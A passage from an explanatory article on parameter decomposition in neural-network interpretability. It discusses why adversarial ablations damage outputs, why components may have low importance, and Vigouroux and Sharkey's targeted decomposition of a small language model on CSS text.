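| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, the altered model therefore assigns high probability to wrong tokens, even though the search left intact every component with an importance of 1.

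The supposedly unnecessary weights can therefore change the output drastically, even if they don't in the intact network. Suppose 10,000 components each move a token's score by 0.01, up or down at random. Their total is typically about 1 in magnitude. Removing a random half reduces it to about 0.7, but removing all the negative ones raises it to about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same problem in theoretical models with more circuits than neurons, where each inactive circuit adds a little noise. The interference weights in the small Anthropic model are the same kind of noise.

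Ablation can also activate weights that are idle in the intact network. Suppose two components always receive the same signal and write $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their sum is $(2, 0)$, so the second coordinate is always zero, and a leftover weight that reads it has no effect. If the search removes only one of the two components, the second coordinate becomes nonzero and the leftover weight has an effect. A failure under adversarial ablation therefore doesn't prove that the original network was using all the weights involved.

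Such coincidences are unlikely to explain all the damage, because the search had to use the same values of $r_c$ for all 128 texts in a batch, a restriction meant to stop it from exploiting noise in a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would rule out some sensible decompositions, but their decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that much higher robustness is achievable. They don't know how much is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations that someone studying or editing the model would realistically perform.

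### Why a component may never be needed

A low importance has several possible explanations, and the importance estimate alone cannot distinguish them:

| Why the component is never needed | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| It is a spare slot | Its weights are close to zero |
| It contains initialization residue | It overlaps with the saved initial matrix |
| It reads an unreachable direction | It receives no signal, and the earlier layers cannot produce one |
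| It serves inputs missing from the data | It becomes important on other inputs |
| It duplicates another component | Removing both does more harm than removing either one |

More than one explanation can be true at once, because leftover initialization is most likely to survive along directions that never receive a signal. Bushnaq and colleagues also measure how strongly each component responds to the incoming activations, whether or not that response matters later in the network. This distinguishes components that receive no signal from those whose signal has little effect, but determining where their weights came from requires the initial checkpoint. Even components with high importance can be left over from initialization, as in networks with frozen random layers.

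Whether a component counts as dead or merely rare depends on a threshold. A component that is fully needed at only one position in two million has an average importance of 0.0000005 and counts as dead. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so such a component could have been useful about 26,000 times during training.

### Decomposing only part of a model's behaviour

The choice of data matters most when researchers deliberately restrict it. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the weights a model needs for chosen inputs and put everything else into a full-rank remainder. The network has to work without the remainder on the chosen data, while on other data the remainder is always fully on.

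They applied this to the same four-layer model, using CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The method returned 1,638 components and took about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On every other kind of text they tested, the divergence was at least 2, and on English the model tended to repeat "the". The rest of the original model was unnecessary for CSS but clearly contained much of what it had learned about other text.

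Data from outside the target also constrain the components. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the five-input toy network using only one of its inputs, the components' weights for the other four took arbitrary values, because those inputs were always zero. Many unneeded components also had nonzero weights. In a 12-layer language model, components found from two short prompts alone reproduced the right outputs on those prompts, but removing them caused heavy side effects on other text. Training the decomposition on ordinary text as well avoided most of these side effects.

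The CSS decomposition also used weight decay on components that never became important. As these components shrink, their weights move into the remainder, whereas the size penalty in the full method encourages the opposite. Whether the unused weights end up in the components or the remainder therefore depends on the training settings as well as the network.

The method can also miss duplicate mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small model to copy a number using two attention layers, either of which could do the task alone. Because the method uses as few components as possible, it missed many components in these layers and left their weights in the remainder. They found preliminary evidence of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Someone who wanted to delete a fact could therefore remove every component that seems to store it and still leave a working copy behind. Vigouroux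 and Sharkey note that decompositions of the full data have the same unsolved problem.

In the online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a reader questioned the requirement that the components sum to the network's weights, arguing that circuits sharing the same weights should add up to more than the original matrix. One of the paper's authors replied that in the team's theoretical models of such circuits, the weights do sum to those of the network. The author added that if later layers don't use the results of many computations, the method probably won't find many components that ever activate. This explains why unused computations should have low importance, but not where their weights end up.
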